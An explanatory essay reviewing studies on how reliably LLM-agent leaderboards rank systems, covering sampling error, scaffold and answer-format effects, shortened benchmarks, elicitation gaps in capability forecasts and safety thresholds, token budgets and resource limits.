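A leaderboard can have a reliability of 0.99 for systems even if its top ten are in nearly random order. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 26 systems, which form 325 pairs. Its reliability of 0.993 implies that about 9 of those pairs are in the wrong order, and nearly all of these errors would be between systems with similar scores. Reliability is high because the leaderboard also includes systems that solve almost nothing, which any test can separate from the leaders.

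*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* compares all 45 pairs among the top ten of 134 submissions to the full SWE-bench Verified. It counts one system as better if its lead is at least 2 points, the 95% interval for the lead excludes zero, and the result holds when each of the 12 code repositories has equal weight. Only 5 pairs meet all three criteria. For 39 pairs, the lead is too small or too uncertain, and for one the conclusion depends on the weighting. After a correction for testing 45 pairs at once, no lead is distinguishable from zero.

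Weighting repositories equally makes this a demanding test. A system that solves 79% of 500 issues has a margin of error of about ±3.6 percentage points if every issue counts equally, and roughly double that if small repositories count as much as large ones. More pairs would probably pass a test of which system solves more issues of the kind the benchmark contains. But even with issues weighted equally, sampling error is larger than most gaps within a top ten.

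The public results for Terminal-Bench 2.0 show the same contrast between close and distant ranks. They cover 26 agents and 89 tasks, with at least five attempts at each task. Repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, so the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of tasks. On that basis, 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbouring agents could be due to chance, but about three quarters of all 325 pairs are far enough apart to distinguish. Treating all 52,104 attempts as independent would make the uncertainty intervals about half as wide and many of the close gaps wrongly look real.

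Changing the scaffold can move an agent by much more than one place in that list. Claude Haiku 4.5 differs by 22 points between two scaffolds, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 15 points across four. This doesn't show that the scaffold matters more than the model, because it compares the widest gaps between scaffolds with the narrowest gaps between agents. Gemini 3 Pro varies by only 4 points across four scaffolds. The uneven effects may reflect an interaction between model and scaffold, but each scaffold in these records ran with only one model, so a model's unusually high score could come from a scaffold that would help every model equally.

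*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* treats each leaderboard entry as a full system. On τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, one model's success rate on telecom tasks ranged from 42% to 99% across four ways of running the test. A claim about models alone therefore needs several scaffolds for each model and several models in each scaffold, the same requirement that Hardy and colleagues reach by a different argument. The Terminal-Bench records meet only half of this requirement. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard meets all of it on some benchmarks, but on USACO it does so with a single model.

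## Running fewer tasks, or changing the answer format

Extra tasks often add little to the reliability of an agent leaderboard, so an evaluator may be able to drop many of them without changing the ranking. This works well for ranking complete systems but less well for ranking close versions of one agent, and it doesn't make a ranking of models less dependent on the scaffold. Some evidence from multiple-choice tests also suggests that the questions that best separate models are the ones whose results depend most on how the evaluator asks them.

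### Keeping tasks of medium difficulty

Ndzomga proposes shortening a benchmark by running new agents only on the tasks that between 30% and 70% of past agents solved. Ndzomga tested this rule on eight benchmarks, with results from 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

Tasks of medium difficulty separate the most pairs of agents. Among 20 agents, which form 190 pairs, a task that 10 agents solve separates 100 pairs, while a task that only 2 solve separates 36. The number of separated pairs is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents that solve the task, so it is largest when half of them do.

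Item response theory, a branch of statistics used to design exams, leads to the same expression. In its simplest form, an agent of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

If an agent passes a task with probability p, a small increase in its ability raises p at a rate of p(1 − p), and the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is also p(1 − p). The Fisher information, which measures how precisely a result determines the agent's ability, is the square of the rate divided by the variance, so it too equals p(1 − p). It is 0.25 for a task with a 50% chance of success, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and about 0.05 at 5% or 95%. One task of medium difficulty therefore provides about as much information as five very hard or very easy ones.

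The table shows how many tasks the rule kept and how well the shortened lists reproduced the full ranking, averaged over several ways of testing. The last two columns are for random lists of the same length.

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Rho, medium tasks | Rho, average random list | Rho, worst random list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.962 |
| GAIA | 82 of 165 | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.872 |
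| τ-bench Airline | 28 of 50 | 0.944 | 0.860 | 0.708 |
| USACO | 93 of 307 | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.700 |
| Online Mind2Web | 95 of 300 | 0.921 | 0.808 | 0.543 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 21 of 50 | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.695 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 15 of 45 | 0.901 | 0.780 | 0.588 |
| SciCode | 4 of 65 | 0.736 | 0.364 | −0.189 |

The rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% on the benchmarks other than SciCode. It fails on SciCode because most of its tasks are too hard for nearly every agent, and only four fall in the band. Ndzomga suggests widening the band when it contains fewer than a tenth of the tasks, and running the full benchmark if that doesn't help.

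Ndzomga always chose the tasks without using the results of the agents under test. Rho averaged 0.947 when only the single test agent was left out, and 0.931 when the test agents came from a scaffold that wasn't used in choosing the tasks. Predictions of the agents' full scores worsened much more with a new scaffold. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. With the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, it fell from 0.90 to 0.65.

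On Terminal-Bench, GAIA and USACO, the average random list did almost as well as the medium tasks. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) similarly found that, for language models, neither of two methods for choosing informative questions reliably beat random choice at reproducing a full ranking. That test was easy because the full ranking came from the same statistical model that scored the shortened lists. Still, the main advantage of Ndzomga's rule may be that it protects against an unlucky draw, which matters to an evaluator who will draw only one list.

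All these correlations are somewhat inflated because the shortened and full lists share results from the same runs. If all the agents were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, their scores on a fraction f of the tasks would still correlate at about √f with their full scores, or 0.63 for 40% of the tasks. Ndzomga's correlations are far above that, so the shortened lists measure real differences. But scores from new runs on the short list would probably correlate less with earlier full scores than the table shows.

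The rule is also least informative about unusually strong agents, because p describes past agents and not the new one. An agent whose ability is 3 log-odds units above the past average has a 95% chance of solving a task that an average agent solves half the time, so the evaluator learns little from the result. A task that an average agent solves 10% of the time gives nearly five times as much information about this agent, but the rule would discard it. Ndzomga accepts that a large jump in capability can make a chosen list obsolete, and recommends occasional full runs and choosing new tasks if rho falls below 0.75. That threshold is lenient, because with normally distributed scores, a rho of 0.75 means that about 22% of pairs are in the wrong order.

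An evaluator can avoid a fixed band by choosing each task based on the agent's earlier results. Johnson and Helm (2026) did this for 107 systems on SWE-bench Verified in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*. When predicting a system's score, they excluded every other system with a model from the same family. After 20 tasks chosen this way, the predicted score was off by an average of 3.4 points, compared with 4.8 points after 20 random tasks. They did not measure how accurately the predicted scores ranked the systems.

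### Why systems keep their order when models don't

Ndzomga's rankings on Online Mind2Web hold up when the scaffold changes, with a rho of 0.909, whereas Hardy and colleagues report an agreement of only 0.151 between two scaffolds on the same benchmark. Both results can be right because they concern different rankings.

| System | Score on all tasks | Score on medium tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model X in scaffold P | 50 | 44 |
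| Model Y in scaffold Q | 48 | 41 |
| Model Y in scaffold P | 45 | 37 |
| Model X in scaffold Q | 40 | 30 |

The shortened list ranks the four systems in the same order as the full list. On both lists, model X beats model Y in scaffold P but loses to it in scaffold Q. The short list is therefore reliable for choosing a finished agent, but neither list shows which model is better.

In Ndzomga's experiment, every model stays in its own scaffold and only the task list shrinks. Testing on an unfamiliar scaffold checks whether tasks that separated agents in the old scaffolds also separate agents in the new one, not whether a model keeps its rank when its scaffold changes.

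Hardy and colleagues' reliability formulas also imply that dropping tasks does little harm to the ranking of systems or of models. If an evaluator kept 95 of Online Mind2Web's 300 tasks at random, reliability would fall from 0.974 to about 0.92 for systems, and from 0.148 to about 0.14 for models.

Ndzomga's explanation for the stable rankings includes a formula that the experiment didn't test, which predicts a model's full score in a new scaffold from its short-list scores in earlier ones. Ndzomga argues that models should keep roughly the same order in the new scaffold, because a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one. That may be true of models with very different abilities. But the experiment took each agent's short-list and full scores from the same scaffold, so the high correlations are not evidence that the order holds across scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues'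 result for Online Mind2Web counts against that claim.

### Versions of a single agent

Developers often have to compare versions of the same agent that may differ only by a new prompt or tool. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies this case for a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions, and one run takes about three hours. The paper uses 574 runs from 52 days of development, the earlier half to set up four ways of running fewer questions and the later half to test them.

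The simplest method runs a random sample of the questions. Caching skips any question that recent runs have nearly always passed or nearly always failed, and records the usual result instead. The fixed-subset method sorts the questions by difficulty, divides them into equal groups and takes one question from the middle of each. Adaptive testing chooses each question according to the answers so far. She and Lin tried two versions of it, one that describes a run by a single overall ability and one that allows several abilities. The table gives the average error in the predicted score, in percentage points, and the agreement with the full ranking.

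| Method | Score error, about 100 questions | Tau, about 100 questions | Score error, about 200 questions | Tau, about 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2.94 | 0.751 | 1.79 | 0.829 |
| Caching | 7.36 | 0.732 | 4.62 | 0.846 |
| Fixed subset | 2.65 | 0.770 | 1.40 | 0.859 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 0.760 | 1.37 | 0.873 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 0.819 | 1.03 | 0.894 |

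With 200 questions, the best method ordered about 95% of pairs correctly and the random sample about 91%. Spearman's rho at that length was between 0.957 and 0.982 for every method. She and Lin still adopted the fixed subset, because it is simpler to operate and every version answers the same questions.

Caching produced by far the largest score errors but ranked the versions about as well as a random sample did. It gives different versions the same recorded result on a skipped question, so the versions share much of the error, and shared error doesn't change their order.

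At its most aggressive setting, caching also comes close to testing Ndzomga's rule, because it runs only the questions that between 30% and 70% of recent runs passed. These made up about a fifth of the benchmark, and they ranked the versions slightly less well than a random fifth did. One possible reason is that She and Lin rebuilt the cache every day, so versions from different days received different recorded results. Another is that a 50% pass rate can mean either that half the versions reliably pass the question, which makes it very informative, or that every version passes it half the time by luck, which makes it useless for ranking them. Luck is a more likely explanation for versions of one agent than for a leaderboard of very different agents.

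She and Lin also applied the fixed subset, unadjusted, to 299 runs from five other agent families. With 200 questions, tau was about 0.86 when they pooled the families. Within one family of 51 runs, it was only 0.36, meaning about 68% of pairs of runs were in the right order, even though the average score error in that family was just 1.67 points.

The likely reason is that those 51 runs were nearly equal. If they had differed only by luck, a random 200 of the 519 questions should have given a correlation of √(200/519), or 0.62, with the full ranking. The measured rho for random questions was 0.622. The formula predicts 0.54 for 150 questions and 0.31 for 50, and the measured values were 0.539 and 0.314. If the differences were mostly luck, a single run of the full benchmark couldn't have ranked these versions reliably either.

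A developer choosing between this week's two candidates may be closer to that case than to the main experiment, where the runs clearly differed by much more than luck would explain. She and Lin acknowledge that rank correlations don't directly measure whether a short test leads to the right decision about a release. With the fixed subset of 200 questions, a version that was 1 point better on the full benchmark would score lower about a third of the time if the two versions' errors were normally distributed and independent. The true figure is probably lower, because both versions answer the same questions and share some of the error.

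### The same questions in 26 formats

Changing the format of the same questions can also change a ranking. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open models the same 3,679 four-option questions from four benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, in 26 formats. In 24 of these, the model writes the label of its answer. These 24 formats combine six orders of the options with four prompts, three of which label the options with letters and one with digits. The other two formats don't list the options. Instead, as in DataDecide, the evaluator counts the option whose text the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer.

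Google's gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89% depending on the answer format. Parupudi used the ranking from one of the letter formats as the reference, and an average of 29% of model pairs changed order relative to it in the other formats. Four different models each came first in at least one format.

| Model | Formats in which it came first | Typical lead, in questions |
|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 16 | 181.5 |
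| qwen3-14b | 8 | 98.5 |
| llama3.3-70b | 1 | 1 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 1 | 3 |

Parupudi then shortened the test to 100 questions, chosen either at random or for how well they discriminate. A question discriminates well if the models that answer it correctly are also the ones with high overall scores, and many methods for shortening benchmarks look for such questions. The number of models that could come first rose from 4 to an average of 5.1 with random questions and 5.7 with the most discriminating ones, so most of the increase came from having fewer questions. The difference of about 0.6 between the two methods is imprecise because, with 12 models, so many questions tie on discrimination that Parupudi had to fill 64 of the 100 places at random. Depending on the draw, the number of models that could come first ranged from 4 to 7.

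### Why informative questions can be fragile

Parupudi calls a question fragile for a model if the model gets it right in some formats and wrong in others. On average, a question was fragile for 85% of the models, but the 100 most discriminating questions were fragile for an average of 96%. Across all questions, discrimination and fragility had a correlation of 0.28, which is modest but too large to be chance.

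The formula for p suggests why the two go together. A small change in log-odds, whether from ability or format, changes p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. Questions that many models are close to getting either right or wrong therefore separate models well, but are also sensitive to format. For example, if a new format lowers a model's log-odds of success by 0.5, its chance falls by 12 points on a question it had a 50% chance of getting right, but by only 3 points on one where its chance was 95%.

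Parupudi's measure exaggerates how fragile the questions are, though. A model that guesses at random in each of six option orders has an 82% chance of being right at least once and wrong at least once, so the measure usually counts guessing as fragility. Parupudi also limited written answers to eight tokens and marked an answer wrong if it contained no recognisable label. A model that began with an explanation could therefore be marked wrong even if its full answer would have been right. Parupudi leaves separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to later work.

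The count of four winners also drops to two without the probability-based formats. Llama3.3-70b won only one of these two formats, by one question, and mixtral-8x7b won only the other, by three. These formats may be poor measures for models trained to reply to instructions, but Parupudi includes them because they are the default in widely used evaluation software.

The reversal between the other two models is much better supported. Qwen3-14b won all six formats with digits, by at least 91 questions each time, and gemma4-31b won all twelve formats that used the two plainer letter prompts. But the digit prompt generally lowered scores. Qwen3-14b scored 60% to 63% with digits, compared with 80% in the reference format. An evaluator would have good reason to suspect the digit prompt and trust the letter prompts, but only after seeing both sets of results.

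Parupudi tested only multiple-choice questions, not agents. For an agent, the closest equivalent of the answer format is the scaffold, which also affects which tasks a model solves. A shortened list of tasks chosen to separate models in one scaffold might therefore separate them differently in another. To find out, an evaluator would have to run the same models in several scaffolds and compare how often the winner changes between scaffolds on the full list and on the shortened one.

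## Weak elicitation and tight resources in capability forecasts and safety tests

Some decisions depend on a system's score, whatever its rank. Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards to any model that can complete 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks. With good tools and a large budget, model A would score 60% and model B 54%. In a bare scaffold, they score 35% and 30%. The bare test ranks them correctly, but a developer who relied on it would release both without the promised safeguards.

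Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into prompts, tools, attempts and resources to draw out what a model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's scores with weak and strong elicitation. When evaluators decide whether a model passes a capability threshold, weak elicitation mostly leads them to underestimate it. A model that clearly passes under weak elicitation has shown the ability, but one that falls short may still have it.

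How much elicitation is enough depends on who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, checks whether their elicitation matches what potential attackers could manage. One policy scored 50% on this criterion. It lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but doesn't explain why these are enough or relate them to what likely attackers would do. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about one test configuration.

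### A forecast at two levels of elicitation

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted how well the best agents would do on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026. It fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from that rating to the benchmark score.

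The researchers made the forecast twice, once with low elicitation and once with high. For low elicitation, they ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a Bash shell, a Python shell and a file editor, and ended each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. For high elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards, whose scaffolds often had prompts written for the benchmark or used more compute on each task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

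| SWE-bench Verified | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 33% | 62.2% |
| Forecast for January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Best result in February 2026 | 76.8% | 80.9% |
| Forecast date for reaching 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |

The actual high-elicitation figure comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The nearest equivalent for low elicitation is the benchmark's own run of many models in mini-SWE-agent, where Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8% (Willison, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, 2026). The high forecast was therefore about 6 points too high and the low one 23 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had predicted a gap of 33 points between the two levels, but the actual gap was about 4. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent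 on 1 September 2026, so a model in a bare loop passed 90% at least 16 months before the low forecast's date for that score.

The forecast missed partly because the two simple scaffolds differ. mini-SWE-agent has fewer tools, but the earlier scaffold's limit of 50 messages would have cut off many later agents, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which took 141 steps per task in Liu and Han's mini-SWE-agent runs. The leading models of 2026 had also learned in training to reason at length before acting, so a simple scaffold now gets some of the extra computation that only elaborate scaffolds provided before. Pimpale and colleagues had left this reasoning out of their method and warned that the omission could make their forecasts too low.

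Defects in the benchmark complicate the comparison with the high forecast. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models didn't solve consistently, and judged 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, extremely difficult or impossible as written. If no system could pass those problems, scores could not exceed about 84%, which is below the forecast of 87%. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The later scores of 97% may also be partly due to contamination. The forecast was about benchmark scores, so the outcome doesn't show how accurately it predicted the ability to fix software.

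The gap between weak and strong test results was 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude Opus 4.5's scores in mini-SWE-agent and in Anthropic's own scaffold differ by only 4 points. A developer in 2025 who corrected Opus 4.5's weak test results by adding 29 points would have added far too much. The gap shrank partly because scores near the top have less room to rise, but it also fell from about 1.2 to 0.25 in log-odds, which allow for that.

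A small gap between low-elicitation and high-elicitation forecasts can also mean that little effort has gone into elicitation. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high. They attribute the narrower gap to how little work had been done to elicit performance on that benchmark.

Changing the elicitation partway through a series of tests can also distort a forecast. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly as a result, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. It retested key models, and its default graph leaves out results from before the upgrade. A trend line through the old and new results would have made the upgrade's effect look like progress in the models.

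### Three scaffolds on GAIA

The elicitation gap hasn't shrunk everywhere. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, the benchmark for general assistants, with three attempts at each question. Of these questions, 53 were Level 1 and 86 were the harder Level 2. The simplest scaffold was ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Planner-Actor-Rater adds a planning role and a role that checks the answer and can send it back for more work. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then carries it out.

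The table gives the Level 2 results. It leaves out attempts that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service, which affected only the Claude models.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Best minus worst, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 |
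| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 |

A different model came first in each scaffold. Comparing every pair of models across every pair of scaffolds gives 30 cases, and the order reversed in 6 of them. All six reversals were among the top three models, while Sonnet was always fourth and Haiku always fifth.

The evidence that scaffolds change the gaps between models is stronger than the evidence for which model leads in each scaffold. Each of the top scores has a margin of error of roughly 7 or 8 points, so the top-scoring model in a scaffold may not be the best one. But Opus went from 21 points behind GPT-5.5 in ReAct to 6 points ahead in Planner-Actor-Rater. Judging by the published intervals, that shift is about five times its standard error, so the choice of scaffold almost certainly affects the two models differently.

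Whether Opus overtook GPT-5.5 is less certain. Opus lost 43 of its 258 attempts in Planner-Actor-Rater to the connection fault. If those count as failures, Opus scores 69.8%, GPT-5.5 stays ahead, and only 2 of the 30 cases reverse. Opus would have needed to succeed in about half of the lost attempts to tie GPT-5.5, and it succeeded in 84% of its other attempts. But the fault affected attempts that fetched web pages, which may have been harder than average.

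ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had a web browser instead of web search and lacked a text editor, so its low scores may come partly from the tools. The order of the models also changed between the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools. Opus led Gemini by about 8 points in Planner-Actor-Rater and trailed it by nearly 4 in planner-then-executor.

Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. At Level 1 this held within the Claude family, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, Opus had the largest gap of all. Opus may have done well on the easier questions with any scaffold, so that its scores had room to vary only on the harder ones. Or a poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard. Starace's data are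 consistent with both explanations, but in either case an evaluator can't assume that a stronger model needs less elicitation.

GAIA scores show how much a threshold decision could depend on the scaffold, although GAIA doesn't test for dangerous abilities. If the threshold were 70% at Level 2, only GPT-5.5 would cross it in ReAct, but every model except Haiku would cross it in at least one of the three scaffolds. Even the models' best scores may be underestimates, because Starace turned off extended reasoning for all five models to control costs.

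### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR mostly uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one sub-agent gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

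METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed the estimate.

METR suggests that the products do no better because their developers built them to work alongside a person, whereas METR's tests leave the agent on its own. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, even though there was no user.

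The choice of scaffold may still matter. METR compared each product with the scaffold METR already used for that model, and its preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. If that is right, testing both models in the same one of these scaffolds would underestimate one of them.

### Token budgets

A tight token budget can hide an ability just as a poor scaffold can. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 on five benchmarks, allowing ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens per attempt, compared with about 64,000 in typical published tests.

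They also let the model summarise its history when it grew long and submit up to 999 answers. They told the model whether each answer was correct in one condition, and only acknowledged the answer in the other. Such feedback gives the model more help than it would get in many real uses, though an attacker can often see whether an attack has worked.

Performance kept improving well past the usual budgets on some benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but improved less on others. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A small fixed budget can therefore understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. This would hide some of the progress between generations, and it could reverse the ranking of two models if the older one made better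 use of a small budget.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. Evaluators can then see whether performance was still rising when the tokens ran out. Safety tests need both large and small budgets, because large ones indicate what well-funded attackers could achieve and small ones indicate what almost anyone could. Agents can also use tokens to make up for missing components, as they did in the joint government tests when they replaced a tool.

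### Memory and processor limits

Memory and processing power matter too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a test of one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, under six resource settings. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, and the loosest had no limit.

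| Limit | Runs that crashed | Success compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Up about 2 points, within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | Up 6 points |

Tripling the limit reduced crashes by 3.7 points, but success rose by only about 2, which could be chance. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced crashes by another 1.6 points and raised success by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash became a success, more than 2 of those 4 points must have come from something else. Anthropic attributes them to approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites. Fewer crashes can therefore explain at most about 3.5 points of the total gain of 6.

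The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. With five times the baseline memory, the score rose by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

By these figures, two equally good models could appear 6 points apart if one company tested its model without resource limits and a rival enforced them strictly. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the test conditions are documented and match. But the experiment varied the environment of one model at a time, so it doesn't demonstrate a ranking reversal.

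One Terminal-Bench task suggests how resource limits could reverse a ranking. The agent must fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models install standard data-analysis packages and run out of memory before writing any code. Others code the mathematics themselves and stay within the limit. Anthropic repeated the main experiment with other Claude models and found that the size of the effect varied, but it didn't publish the figures needed to tell whether any two models swapped ranks.

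### Estimating each system's gain

An evaluator who lacks the resources for strong elicitation on every system can test a few with both weak and strong elicitation. The evaluator then calculates how much each one gains and checks whether the gains differ by more than the score gaps in the weak ranking.

In Starace's Level 2 results, for example, ReAct can serve as the weak test and each model's best scaffold as the strong one. GPT-5.5 gained 6 points, Gemini 17, Haiku 19, Sonnet 22 and Opus 28. GPT-5.5 led Gemini by 7 points in ReAct but gained 11 fewer, so Gemini moved ahead. Sonnet led Haiku by 21 points in ReAct, and their gains differed by only 3, which was too little to change their order.

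Smaller models can gain more than larger ones from a change of scaffold. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares three sizes of GPT-5.4 in Codex and in Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model only a command line.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

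Mini gained more than the full model, but the full model stayed ahead, with its lead falling from 12 points to 4. Mini and nano changed places, but the gaps between them are only 0.9 and 1.4 points, and mini is 2 points ahead in OpenAI's own published scores, so that reversal may well be noise.

The spread of the gains also gives a rough estimate of the risk of misranking models that an evaluator has tested only with weak elicitation. The five gains on GAIA have a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the difference between two gains would have a standard deviation of about 11.5. If gains are normally distributed and don't depend on the weak score, a 5-point lead in ReAct would reverse about a third of the time, and a 20-point lead about 4% of the time. The true risk is probably somewhat lower, because sampling error accounts for part of the spread. But the estimate applies only to models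 like those in the sample. An evaluator who had measured the gain only for GPT-5.5 would have badly underestimated it for the Claude models.

Gains measured on only a few models are much less useful for deciding whether a system reaches a threshold. The average gain on GAIA was 18 points, but with only five models, a 95% prediction range for the next model's gain extends to about 43 points. A model that scored 50% in ReAct might therefore score as high as 93% on the strong test. An evaluator can use this range to clear systems far below the threshold, but has to run the strong test on any system whose weak score plus a plausible gain would reach it.
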